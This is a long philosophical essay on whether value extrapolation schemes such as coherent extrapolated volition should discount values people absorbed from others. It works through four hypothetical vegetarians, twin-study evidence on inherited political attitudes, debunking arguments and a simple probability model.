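# Should value extrapolation discount commitments that come from social influence?

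## What is value extrapolation, and what would discounting a value mean?

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person or group would value under improved conditions, such as fuller information and longer reflection, and to use the answer as a guide to what they should pursue. Philosophers have used it to explain what is good for a person, and some AI researchers have used it to describe what a very powerful AI system should do on people's behalf. Both uses need an idealization procedure, which specifies the improvements. The procedure starts from people's current attitudes, including their commitments, which are the values, moral beliefs and lasting aims that they hold for their own sake and act on.

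Hardly anyone reached all of their commitments alone. Four people might all think that eating animals is wrong, feel it equally strongly and have stopped eating meat, but have come to this view in different ways. Ana adopted it out of deference to a friend whose judgment she trusts, without really grasping the friend's reasons. Ben adopted it out of conformity, as his circle took it up over a couple of years. Clara adopted it through charismatic persuasion, largely because of a gifted speaker's appeal. Dev reasoned his way to it from things he already believed about suffering. An extrapolation could start by giving all four commitments equal weight, or it could discount Ana's, Ben's and Clara's, giving each less weight than Dev's because it came from social influence.

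### From two boxes to all of humankind

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) to distinguish a person's decision (here, box A) from the person's "volition" (here, box B). Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but wouldn't help him. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and he will predictably look back and wish he had.

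The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that nobody would ordinarily call this extrapolation, but people do it all the time. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, gives an example. Someone asks a friend for orange juice, but the refrigerator has none, so the friend brings lemonade, guessing that the person who asked would want it if he knew there was no orange juice.

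The gap is much wider when Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what computer code he would want a safe superintelligence to run. Supplying one missing fact is no longer enough. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he cannot yet ask, and the different people he might become would probably write different programs. Yudkowsky names three problems: spread, which is unpredictability in what the extrapolated person would want; muddle, which is self-contradiction; and distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is today. He would have humans extrapolate one another's wishes only over short distances, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should go no further.

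Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to everybody at once. Yudkowsky proposed it as the goal for a superintelligent AI, assuming that its makers had solved the technical problem of giving it a goal. He meant it as a first step, a way of asking humankind what to do next, and said he might abandon it the following year. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum entry last edited in April 2026, still summarizes the idea in its 2004 wording. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, however, calls it far too hard a target for anyone's first attempt at machine intelligence.

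The original definition concerns what people would wish if they "knew more", as in the diamond example, and "thought faster", which covers thinking better as well as longer. Yudkowsky illustrates faster thinking with a person who has an elaborate plan of ropes and sticks for getting a banana. With another week to think, that person would find and prefer a plan that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. The definition also concerns what people would wish if they "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred simply hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

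The next condition is a social one, that people "had grown up farther together". Several others cover how to handle the result. Where nobody could predict which way humankind will go, the procedure should leave the options open. It should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they clash, giving strong and settled wishes more weight than weak and muddled ones. How to add up many people's wishes is a separate problem. The procedure should use only the desires that a person would want it to use. Finally, it should be able to rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated selves would want that.

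In this scheme, how much a wish counts depends on its strength, muddle, spread and distance. A wish's origin is not one of these factors, so a discount for social influence would be an addition to the scheme, unless people themselves wished their extrapolation to include one.

### Relatives in moral philosophy

CEV resembles some older theories, which differ on what role a person's history should play in the procedure. According to ideal-adviser theories, as Norlin (1995) put it in reviewing a critique by the philosopher Connie Rosati, what is good for a woman is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in intellect and imagination, her situation and the ways her life might go. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the version that Peter Railton published in 1986. Railton takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who has the same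 starting point but complete and vivid knowledge and no defect in reasoning about means. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself, because A+ may have no use for things that A badly needs. For example, someone who knows everything about his own body does not want a medical check-up, but that doesn't mean A shouldn't have one.

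Railton includes A's own history in what A+ knows. An ideal adviser to Clara would therefore know all about the speaker and that evening. Knowing this, the adviser could still want Clara to keep her commitment or to lose it, because the theory has no separate rule about where commitments come from.

Idealizing subjectivism goes further and makes the procedure determine what value is. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, only if, and *because* that person would favour it after going through some idealization procedure. The "because" separates the view from its rivals. Suppose that a perfectly informed Dev would value friendship. A believer in independent moral facts can say that friendship is good and that full information let Dev notice it. An idealizing subjectivist has to say that friendship is good for Dev because the informed Dev values it. Adding a discount to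 the procedure would therefore change what is valuable for Ana, Ben and Clara, rather than correct for a faulty instrument, and anyone who added it could not defend it by appealing to right answers that exist independently of any procedure.

Of the methods related to value extrapolation, reflective equilibrium has the most developed debate about which attitudes to include. People using it adjust their judgments about cases and their general principles to each other until they agree. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. John Rawls, who developed its best-known form, included only "considered judgments", the ones people make when they are calm and reasonably informed, want to get the answer right, feel confident of it, and stand neither to gain nor to lose by it.

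These conditions concern a person's state when judging. Of the four vegetarians, Ana can pass because she is calm and confident and has nothing at stake, and Rawls's test doesn't require her to have reached the view by herself. Ben may fail if his friends would drop him for ordering a steak, because he then has something to lose. Clara probably failed on the night of the speech but may well pass a month later. The test therefore excludes some socially influenced judgments, but it does so because the person is under pressure or agitated, rather than because of where the judgment came from.

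### Social influence in the 2004 proposal

Yudkowsky wants CEV to include people's influence on one another. He says it should not extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone "in a padded cell". One reason is accuracy, since people predictably do interact. The other is moral, since he wants the extrapolation to include the "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", where memetic forces are those that spread ideas from mind to mind. If Ben were extrapolated for a thousand years with nobody to talk to, the resulting person would be a poor guide to what the sociable Ben wants, and might be less kind.

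But he doesn't include every social influence either. Extrapolated humankind may judge that some ways in which ideas spread are not worth extrapolating, and his example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. He says that social forces are counted "if we want them to be." Before working out what Fred would want an AI to do, the procedure has to determine the answer to "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" A discount could in principle enter at this step. If Ben would rather not have his extrapolation run on attitudes he absorbed from his circle, they are excluded by his own choice.

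Yudkowsky is firm that having a cause doesn't count against a value. Every claim that we should care about some XYZ comes from a human brain and so has a physical explanation, but he writes, "This does not devalue XYZ." He is surely right about that. Dev's argument has causes too, including his teachers and a bookshop. If having a cause were enough for a discount, the discount would apply to everyone equally and change nothing. Anyone who wants to discount Clara's value but not Dev's must therefore say what is wrong with her *kind* of cause.

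It also matters who decides which values to discount. Yudkowsky considers biasing the extrapolation towards compassion and away from hatred, but objects that calling compassion good is itself someone's judgment, and the extrapolation already takes such judgments as input. The same objection applies to a programmer who distrusts fashion and charisma and writes a penalty for their influence into the code. That distrust is another commitment, very likely one the programmer picked up from other people, and the extrapolation would not test it as it tests the others.

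The later Arbital pages keep most of this but change the emphasis. They list three directions of extrapolation for an individual (more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, more self-knowledge and self-control), and growing up together is not among them. They also distinguish valid arguments from those that merely change people's minds, such as, in the extreme case, a spinning pattern of pixels that hacks the viewer's brain. The person's own higher-level standards are supposed to draw this distinction. As a backup plan, Arbital describes a version of CEV that does delete something: the decision processes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they held unchecked power. The page presents this as close to the smallest filter possible. The filter selects by content regardless of origin, so it would remove a ruthless streak whether someone was born with it or learned it from a demagogue,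 and it would keep Clara's concern for animals no matter who had persuaded her.

### Where a commitment came from and what holds it up

The labels on the four vegetarians describe what first caused each commitment, which may differ from its present basis, meaning what sustains it now. Ana could have spent the years since reading about animal minds, so that she would now hold her view even if she learned that her friend was a fraud. Dev could have forgotten his argument and kept his diet because all his friends are vegetarians. In that case, a rule based on origins would discount Ana's commitment and spare Dev's, even though Dev's is now the one that depends on social influence.

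People can also find it hard to tell a value's origin from its present basis. In a later post, *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky describes Bob, who grew up Christian and now regards that upbringing as an invalid influence on his moral views. Bob sincerely thinks his verdict against abortion follows from the principles he now accepts, but it comes from his upbringing. The origin of his view is still part of its present basis, though he doesn't know it. Yudkowsky adds that he and Robin Hanson seem to disagree about how far to trust Bob's account of his own morals.

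Learning where a commitment came from might act as what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. For example, a visitor who sees a wall that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, loses his reason for thinking the wall is red, though it may still be red. Suppose Ana learns that the friend who convinced her that eating animals is wrong had barely thought about the question and was repeating a slogan. If she believed it only because she trusted her friend, her belief has lost its support, though nothing has shown that eating animals is fine. If she has since done her own reading, the news discredits how she came to the belief but not her current reasons for holding it.

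Dev's belief would be undercut, as Ana's was, if someone showed him that the third step of his argument doesn't follow. Since private reasoning can also be undercut, the case for discounting social influence needs some reason to think that what people learn from others is undercut more often, or more thoroughly, than what they reason out for themselves.

Betty, an example from writing on idealizing subjectivism, feels passionately about a cause. She would reject those feelings if she knew that they came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. Arbital gives a similar example of a person who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of kindness. He would change his mind if he saw a printout of his emotions, which would show a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

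Betty is an easy case because her wish to impress Beatrice still influences her, and she would disown that wish. Accurate self-knowledge is enough for the procedure to discount her commitment, without a rule against social influence. Ben, told the same sort of thing about himself, might be untroubled and say that everyone has to hear about factory farms from somebody. The endorsement test counts a value if its holder would keep it after learning how it was acquired, so it counts Ben's value but not Betty's. Richard Brandt proposed a similar test, and critics object that a procedure of this sort can end up approving itself.

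### Keep, re-examine, down-weight or delete

An extrapolation could treat a commitment like Ana's in four ways. It could keep the commitment at full strength, regardless of where it came from. It could re-examine the commitment, starting with it at full strength but giving Ana what she lacks, such as her friend's reasons, the objections to them and an account of how she came to agree, and then seeing whether she still holds it. It could down-weight the commitment, or it could delete it before the reflection starts.

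Down-weighting and deletion differ only in degree. A discount multiplies a commitment's strength *s* by a factor *d* between 0 and 1, and deletion is the case where *d* is 0. Suppose Ana's objection to eating animals has strength 10 and outweighs her fondness for the family's Sunday lamb, which has strength 6. If *d* is one half, the objection's strength falls to 5 and the extrapolated Ana eats meat. But she learned to love Sunday lamb at her parents' table, and if the same discount reduces that fondness to 3, the objection outweighs it again. A discount changes the result only when it applies to some of a person's values and not to the values that compete with them. The result therefore depends heavily on which values the person applying the discount considers socially acquired, and people tend to notice social influence on new opinions but overlook it in old habits.

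The choice between re-examining a commitment and deleting it closely parallels the dispute over Rawls's filter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender of reflective equilibrium who suspects some judgments of bias can either exclude them beforehand or admit them and revise them in light of psychology. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue for admitting them, because a filter may exclude something valuable. They cite the case of a person who hesitantly judged that homosexuality was not a sin at a time when most people thought it was. Rawls's demand for confidence would have excluded that judgment. Reflection can also correct or vindicate a commitment only if it is admitted, and the facts that made it look suspect can still count against it during the weighing.

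Rechnitzer and Schmidt do see a use for filters when an inquiry is short of time. That exception is of little help to someone who wants to discount values in an extrapolation, because the procedure lets people think longer and faster. A committee with only an afternoon might reasonably ignore opinions that its members picked up last week, but an idealized Ana would have enough time to examine hers.

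There is, however, a serious argument for testing commitments more strictly before reflection begins. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who starts from the judgment that people are morally required to kill at random now and then, and who makes everything else fit around it. If reflection only makes starting commitments consistent, a baseless one can come out looking respectable. Rechnitzer and Schmidt answer that proper reflection has to consider every relevant argument and rival theory, and that the random-killing judgment would almost certainly lose to far better supported convictions, though they grant that this isn't guaranteed. Their answer is convincing for random killing, because nearly everything else that people believe counts against it. It is less convincing for a commitment that someone absorbed from a close-knit circle along with a whole set of supporting beliefs,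 because the convictions that are supposed to correct it came from the same circle.

Any procedure that supplies full information and self-knowledge already largely includes re-examination. Betty's cause will not survive it, and if the friend's reasons were good, Ana will come to hold them herself. So down-weighting and deletion make a further difference only to commitments that would have survived re-examination. Suppose Clara learns everything about the speaker, the lighting and the pauses, hears the best case for eating meat, and still thinks it is wrong. Anyone who would still discount her commitment has to identify a flaw in it that her own reflection missed. The obvious reply is that Clara is in Bob's position, because the speaker also shaped the standards by which she now judges the speech.

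## Do people have values underneath the ones they absorbed from others?

If the speaker also shaped the standards by which Clara judges the speech, an extrapolation could try to set those standards aside and start from values that nobody gave her. The most thorough way to do this is a wholesale filter, which deletes every commitment that came from other people and extrapolates from whatever remains. This works only if people hold some values independently of their parents, friends and heroes, and if those values are enough to reflect with.

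### An inherited layer

The boldest case for underlying values treats much moral talk as pretence. On this view, people's values are largely genetic and can hardly change, whether through quiet reflection or the pursuit of status. Social life determines only which values people *pretend* to have, because they benefit from looking like a certain sort of person. Underneath, people do care about one another's happiness, but very unequally. If this is right, a wholesale filter on socially influenced commitments removes pretences and leaves the values alone. Ben's objection to meat, for example, would be a pretence for his social circle, and he would lose none of his real values if it were removed.

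Hidden values are hard to find. One proposal is that a person's true values are the ones that make their behavior look most rational. Suppose Ben is having breakfast alone in a hotel, where nobody will ever know what he ate, and he skips the bacon, as he has for years. An objection to eating animals explains this better than a wish to impress friends who aren't there. The method doesn't depend on where a value came from, so it would count Ben's conviction as one of his true values. Many people would eat the bacon, though, and the bluff theory may be right about them.

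Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* contains a more modest and better worked-out proposal. As an alternative to CEV, he suggests defining "human values" for an AI system as the evolved adaptations that humans, as a social animal, have about outcomes. Some of these are tastes, such as those for flowers, seashores or temperatures around 75°F. Others are compromises that allow a group to live together, such as the sense of fairness that restrains someone who would like to have all the money in the town's bank vaults.

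Dearnaley acknowledges that evolved moral intuitions provide only an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. A utility function *u* gives every outcome a number, and it fits the ordering if *u(x)* > *u(y)* whenever the intuitions rank *x* above *y*. It can order the unranked pairs either way, so a great many utility functions fit. All of them put human survival above extinction, but they differ in how they weigh individual rights against group cohesion, and he expects societies to differ there too.

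Evolved values can also depend on upbringing. In the discussion below his proposal, Dearnaley considers whether people who grow up in a society under threat reliably come to prize cohesion. That tendency might be an adaptation, in which case "human values" would include a conditional rule to give cohesion more weight if your society was in danger during your formative years. A filter that removed everything people learned from their society would also remove the information this rule depends on.

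A commenter objects that deriving values from evolved psychology leads towards tribalism, since concern for all of humanity is a late and strange development. Dearnaley argues for including everyone on the grounds that fairness covers all members of one's society and trade has made society global. This may well be a good argument, but it relies on a fact about modern society that a person without any social learning would not know. He also resorts to something like CEV to handle evolved cravings that now do harm, such as those for sugar and fat.

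### Twins, parents and age

Twin studies provide the best evidence that people inherit some of their outlook. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. As *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* explains, this lets researchers divide the variation in a trait into a genetic part (A), a part due to environment that affects siblings equally (C), and a part due to environment unique to each sibling (E). E also includes measurement error. In the simplest model, identical twins correlate at A + C and fraternal twins at ½A + C, so doubling the difference between the two correlations gives A.

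For political attitudes, Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg (2015), in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, cite pooled estimates of 0.40 for A, 0.18 for C and 0.42 for E, based on more than 12,000 pairs of twins in five democracies. On the simple model, these figures correspond to a correlation of 0.58 between identical twins and 0.38 between fraternal twins. The shared-environment component (C) is small but not zero, whereas some classic twin research on personality, reviewed in *Missing compared to what?*, found no sign of a shared-environment effect.

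Genes evidently affect political opinions. Critics have suspected that identical twins agree about politics because their environments are so alike, but Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) found little support for purely environmental explanations of twins' ideological similarity. Schwabe and colleagues also cite a heritability estimate of 0.56 for conservatism from twins who grew up apart, which a shared home can't explain. Genes seem to affect general leanings more than particular loyalties. In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005), Alford, Funk and Hibbing found an important genetic role in attitudes and a more modest one in which party people identify with.

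The most suggestive evidence that people have values underneath the ones they absorbed is how genetic influence on political attitudes changes with age. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) combined repeated surveys of twins in childhood and adolescence with a single survey of adult twins. It found no genetic influence on political attitudes before young adulthood. The effect of the shared family environment, including what parents taught, grew substantially between the ages of 9 and 17. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable throughout adult life. This could mean that people's own values emerge once they live apart from their parents, but the pattern alone does not establish that.

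But people who leave home also start choosing their own company. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, point out that conservative young adults may pick friends and news sources that support views they are partly inclined to by their genes. If identical twins choose similar friends and news sources for this reason, a twin study will count their influence as genetic.

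Kandler and colleagues expected the genetic share to grow with age for this reason. They analyzed answers from 5,089 members of 1,440 German families, with twins aged about 15, 21 and 27, to questions about authoritarianism (roughly, a preference for obedience and convention) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others). The genetic share did not rise significantly for either attitude. For authoritarianism, the influence of environment that only the twins shared did grow, from negligible at 15 to significant among the adults, perhaps because twins talk about politics more with each other and with their friends once they can vote. The study used only four questions per attitude and had limited power to detect differences between ages, so it doesn't overturn the 2009 result, but it does make the idea that values surface after adolescence look much less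 secure.

The German families also show how hard it is to separate what parents pass on through genes from what they pass on by example. For authoritarianism, Kandler and colleagues found significant non-genetic transmission from parents to children. About 17% of the variation, after correction for measurement error, also came from the correlation between genes and home environment, which arises because the same parents supply both. There would be no principled way for a filter to class that 17% as innate or absorbed. For social dominance, parental example made no significant difference, and 37% of the variation came from experiences unique to each person.

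*It Runs in the Family* separates parents' genes from their example more directly, by studying which Swedish adoptees stand for political office. It finds that the parents who raised them strongly affect whether they stand. This is hard to reconcile with twin studies of political participation, which found almost no role for the shared environment. But standing for office is an action rather than a value, and children of politicians may simply learn how to do it.

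*Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) draws on three surveys of 2,471 adult twins over ten years. Both genes and environment helped explain why the twins' views stayed the same, but only environment explained why they changed. So even the stable part of someone's outlook, which seems most likely to be inherited, comes partly from other people and circumstances.

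### What a heritability figure leaves out

Heritability is the share of the *differences* between people in a particular population that genetic differences account for. It doesn't measure how much of any one person's conviction came from genes. Suppose the variation in some attitude is 40 parts genetic, 18 parts shared environment and 42 parts unshared environment. If every family then gave its children the same moral education, the 18 parts would disappear and heritability would rise from 0.40 to 40/82, or about 0.49. It would rise because the culture had become more uniform, even though everyone's values would be at least as cultural as before.

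The same kind of social influence, such as Ana's deference to a friend, can also count toward any of the three parts. Suppose Ana has an identical twin who never met the friend. The friend's influence on Ana then counts as unshared environment. If the sisters had known the friend equally well, it would count as shared environment. If they had grown up apart and each had sought out an earnest friend with strong views about animals, because both were born with a liking for such people, the friends' influence would count as genetic.

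In one survey that Schwabe and colleagues analyze, people answer yes, no or a question mark to phrases such as "School Prayer", "Nuclear Power" and "Busing". Nobody is born with a view on busing, but inherited temperament can influence which view a person picks up. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) found that a score summarizing genetic variants linked to neuroticism was associated with the values people hold. If genes usually influence values through temperament, people inherit dispositions such as anxiety or warmth and learn from their society what to be anxious or warm about. For example, the same inherited tendency toward total commitment might lead one person to become a monk and another a revolutionary.

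### A self made in company

The journalist Will Storr argues in *The Status Game* that moral life is a game in which people gain standing by displaying virtue. He cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. That is weaker evidence than it looks if most of the donors gave to relatives, who would have known anyway. The rules of the game vary by place and change over time. The Malagasy of Madagascar, for example, have a taboo against eating a blind hen. *Guardian* readers voted the birth-control campaigner Marie Stopes Woman of the Millennium, though she had wanted to stop people she considered unfit from having children. People still experience the rules as facts. Arthur Koestler remembered joining the Communist Party in 1931 as a new light pouring in "from all directions across the skull".

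Storr does believe that ancient instructions to appear virtuous and to favour one's own group lie underneath the game. But these are few and vague, and hardly anyone would want an extrapolation to start from them alone. Reflective people play the game too. Philosophers win respect from other philosophers by following arguments where they lead, and Dev may have followed his because he moves among people who admire that. Someone whose circle admires certainty might ask a powerful AI system to make him more moral and mean, in part, that he wants fewer doubts. An extrapolation that gave him years of open-minded reflection would give him something he never asked for and his circle doesn't value.

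One theory of social behaviour holds that conventions, norms and institutions produce personal values, and that these values change when the institutions do. This departs from the usual assumption that people bring fixed preferences to their dealings with others. Its proponents distinguish "thin" morality, which holds across cultures, from "thick" morality, which belongs to one culture. They argue that people can hardly tell the two apart by introspection, because their neighbours punish breaches of both in the same way. Critics reply that biology matters too, since prenatal exposure to alcohol can make a person ill-tempered even where no norm favours ill temper. The proponents answer that they are offering a useful model, not a full list of causes. The theory therefore leaves open whether people have an innate layer of values, but it gives good reason to doubt that Ben, or whoever operates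 the filter, could find that layer by introspection.

The philosopher Charles Taylor makes a more basic objection to the search itself. In *Sources of the Self* (1989) he argues that people acquire a moral outlook by learning a language for it from others, and that they keep defining themselves in conversation with those people, including the ones they have broken with. Clara can't condemn cruelty without a concept of cruelty, and if she comes to distrust the speaker, she will do so in terms she learned from somebody. Taylor is persuasive about how people become able to have values, but less so if the conclusion is that every value is equally a social product. Children also learn to count from other people, but the sum of seven and five doesn't depend on local custom.

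Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), start from a similar picture of the self but keep the idea that people can govern their own lives. Relationships form a person's identity and can develop or damage the capacity to reflect and choose. On this approach, Clara's speaker can be criticized if he left her less able to think about the matter, but not merely for influencing her. This is a reason to examine influences one at a time rather than filter them all out.

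### An appetite for approval

People may inherit a tendency to absorb values from others. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that humans evolved to copy people with prestige. Learning from the best hunter in the group saves years of trial and error, so learners seek his company and defer to him in return. Newcomers who can't yet judge hunting skill can look at whom everybody else defers to. Because nobody knows which of his habits make him successful, learners can benefit from copying him broadly, perhaps including his opinions. The theory explains why Clara might be disposed to adopt convictions from someone a whole hall admires, but it doesn't measure how many of anyone's convictions arrive this way.

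A 2025 hypothesis about the brain goes further. It treats the brain as a learning system with built-in rewards, one of which is for approval. This reward is strongest when a friend or an idol is present and seems pleased with what one is doing, but imagining their reaction triggers a weaker version. This would explain why Ben passes over the bacon at the hotel and feels some pride in doing so, since his friends would approve if they could see him. It would also explain why people are choosy about whose norms they adopt, as when thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

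For extrapolation, the most important part of this hypothesis is its account of which desires people regard as their own. If someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors, and her friends admire walkers, she will tend to see walking as what she really wants and reading in bed as a bad habit. If her friends admire readers, she will tend to see it the other way round. CEV asks what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and on this hypothesis that wish itself comes largely from the people they admire. A filter for social influence would therefore have to remove some of her values and much of the standard by which she sorts the rest.

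The hypothesis is speculative. Nobody has identified the groups of brain cells that it relies on, and one critic complains that if it can explain why people save up for a car, it can explain almost anything. The more general claim has wider support. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms by which people pick up whatever rules prevail around them, keep to those rules and punish those who don't. If this is even roughly right, the filter's defenders have misdescribed the inherited layer, which consists largely of mechanisms for absorbing values. On the approval hypothesis, people in whom the reward is very weak or missing are sociopaths, so someone who removed every effect of approval from Ben should not expect to find a more authentic Ben underneath.

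### The four vegetarians after the filter

A filter that removed every commitment that came from social influence would delete Ana's, Ben's and Clara's objection to eating animals, since each of them got it from other people. They would keep a liking for the taste of meat, a wish for others to think well of them, some partiality towards their own group and perhaps some distress at the sound of an animal in pain. That distress is not yet a commitment, because it doesn't settle whether to give up pork or ignore the animal's pain.

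Ana's objection had strength 10 and her fondness for Sunday lamb had strength 6. Suppose that 4 of the 6 is an inborn taste for fat and salt, and the other 2 is what she learned at her parents' table. The filter reduces the objection to 0 and the fondness to 4, so the extrapolated Ana eats the lamb, even though she has discovered nothing about sheep. The filter keeps her appetite because it came from evolution, which is not obviously a better guide to what matters than a trusted friend.

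Dev worked out his view for himself, but he started from things he already believed about suffering, and he probably learned some of them from other people. If the filter removes those beliefs, it removes his conclusion too. Its defenders could let him keep whatever he can rebuild by reasoning from inborn sympathy alone. But then Ana, Ben and Clara can do the same, because an extrapolation that supplies fuller information will give them Dev's argument. They might still disagree with him if they were born with less sympathy, but that disagreement would come from temperament rather than social influence.

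## Is a value suspect because its holder absorbed it from others?

Deleting everything that people learned from one another would leave them with too little to reflect with. A milder extrapolation could treat a value's social origin as evidence against it. People do this in everyday quarrels when they say "you only think that because your parents did". The careful version is a debunking argument, in which a belief loses support because its cause is unconnected with whether it is true.

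### The belief pill

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated the idea in 2006 with a pill that produces beliefs. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, retell the case with trees. A woman believes that baobabs are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe this. Like the red lamp, the discovery is an undercutting defeater, because it doesn't show that the belief is false. Sinclair quotes Joyce on this point in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. One species of baobab does grow wild in Australia, but the pill would have given her the same belief if none did. Unless she has some other ground for the belief, she should stop being confident in it.

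Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form, which has two premises and a conclusion. Applied to Ben, it runs:

- Causal premise: Ben believes that eating animals is wrong because his circle came to think so.
- Epistemic premise: what his circle comes to think is "off track", meaning that the process behind it doesn't track the truth.
- Conclusion: Ben's belief is unjustified.

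The epistemic premise assumes that there is a truth about eating animals for Ben's belief to match. Constructivists about value deny this, but we can suppose it for now.

Kahane's causal premise requires the off-track influence to explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but nobody thinks worse of relativity for that. Kahane also discusses a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease started Marx thinking along those lines, it might have led him to look for good reasons, which might then have sustained the belief. Ana's later reading about animal minds would rescue her belief in the same way, unless she read only to defend a view she was already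 determined to keep, because then the same influence shaped the reading too.

Kahane argues that being able to give reasons for a value does not make it safe from debunking, because people quickly run out of reasons for their values. Dev can defend his diet by pointing to suffering, but if someone asks why suffering is bad, he can only say that it seems so when he thinks about it. A debunking argument against that last step leaves him with nothing else to appeal to, and it also undermines his conclusion about meat. So Dev's private reasoning protects the steps of his argument better than its starting point.

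### Churchmen and Oxford men

John Stuart Mill raised the social version of this worry in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that a man who distrusts his own judgment relies on "the world", by which he means his party, sect and class. It never troubles him that the same causes that made him a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

In 1961, G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, more or less on a whim. He later realized that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, between sentences that are true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried") and sentences that are true because of how things are ("some bachelors live alone"). Harvard philosophers tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone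 to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) uses his case as its main example.

Cohen's case is in one way more worrying than Mill's, because Cohen had heard both sides and found that this made less difference to his view than where he had studied. Mill's churchman has probably never heard a Buddhist argue, so he could still hope that a fair hearing would settle the matter in his favour.

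But neither case by itself shows that a belief is unreliable. A doctor who blames cholera on bacteria would have blamed bad air if she had trained in 1840, yet that gives her no reason to doubt her view. She can point out, without assuming anything about cholera, that her training was better because microscopes had improved and people had learned to test treatments. The churchman may be unable to explain why London was a better place than Peking to learn about religion, except by saying that London has the right religion.

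### Genes and neighbours

Most of the literature on debunking concerns evolution rather than upbringing, but the argument has the same form. People have certain values because natural selection favoured ancestors who had them, and selection favours whatever aids reproduction, whether or not it is right. Darwin remarked that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

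Culture also involves selection, since values survive only if people pass them on. Some survive because they are catchy, because they flatter those who hold them, or because a ruler had the power to impose them. But people can also pass something on because they examined it and found it convincing. A chain letter spreads because it threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain, whereas a mathematical proof spreads because those who check it find no mistake. Both spread through culture, so there is no single answer to whether culture tracks the truth.

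This changes how much a debunker has to prove. Kahane points out that with evolution, it hardly matters which story about a particular value is correct. If natural selection didn't produce the value, random genetic drift may have, and drift is if anything less likely to track the truth. The debunker only has to show that *some* such story holds. That isn't enough for culture, because some of the possible stories about how Ben's circle came to object to meat would vindicate him. Perhaps one friend worked on a farm, told the others what she saw, and answered their questions over several months. Or perhaps a popular couple went vegetarian and the others followed to avoid cooking two dinners. To debunk Ben's belief, the debunker has to find out which of these happened. Kahane describes the historical explanations that philosophers offer as sketchy speculation, including Nietzsche's claim that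 Christian morality came from the resentment of the weak.

It is also hard to know what would count as culture getting values right. According to one account of prehistory, majority coalitions controlled early human bands and deliberately steered their norms towards the common good. If morality is largely about the common good, this process seems to have moved norms in the right direction. But someone who thinks morality is about individual rights might consider a majority coalition especially untrustworthy.

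### How much being taught a value should count

A little probability theory makes the epistemic premise more precise. Let *V* be a value judgment, such as that eating animals is wrong. The odds on *V* after learning that one's community teaches it are

odds before × P(taught *V* if *V* is correct) / P(taught *V* if *V* is incorrect).

Suppose Ana's community would teach *V* with probability 0.8 if *V* were correct and 0.4 if it weren't. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so if she began at even odds, she should now be at two to one, a probability of two in three. If the community would teach *V* with the same probability either way, whether 0.1 or 0.95, the ratio is 1 and being taught *V* gives her no reason to move from one in two. So a community that was bound to teach *V* gives no evidence for it, even if its members are unanimous.

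The starting probability also matters. If everything else Ana knew put the odds against *V* at nine to one, the same community would raise the probability of *V* only from 10% to about 18%.

On this account, a successful debunking lowers Ana's credence that eating animals is seriously wrong from two in three back to one in two, not to zero. An extrapolation that deleted her objection and kept her fondness for lamb would treat the objection as refuted, when it had only lost one source of support. Many cautious people would still avoid eating lamb if they thought there were even odds that eating animals is seriously wrong.

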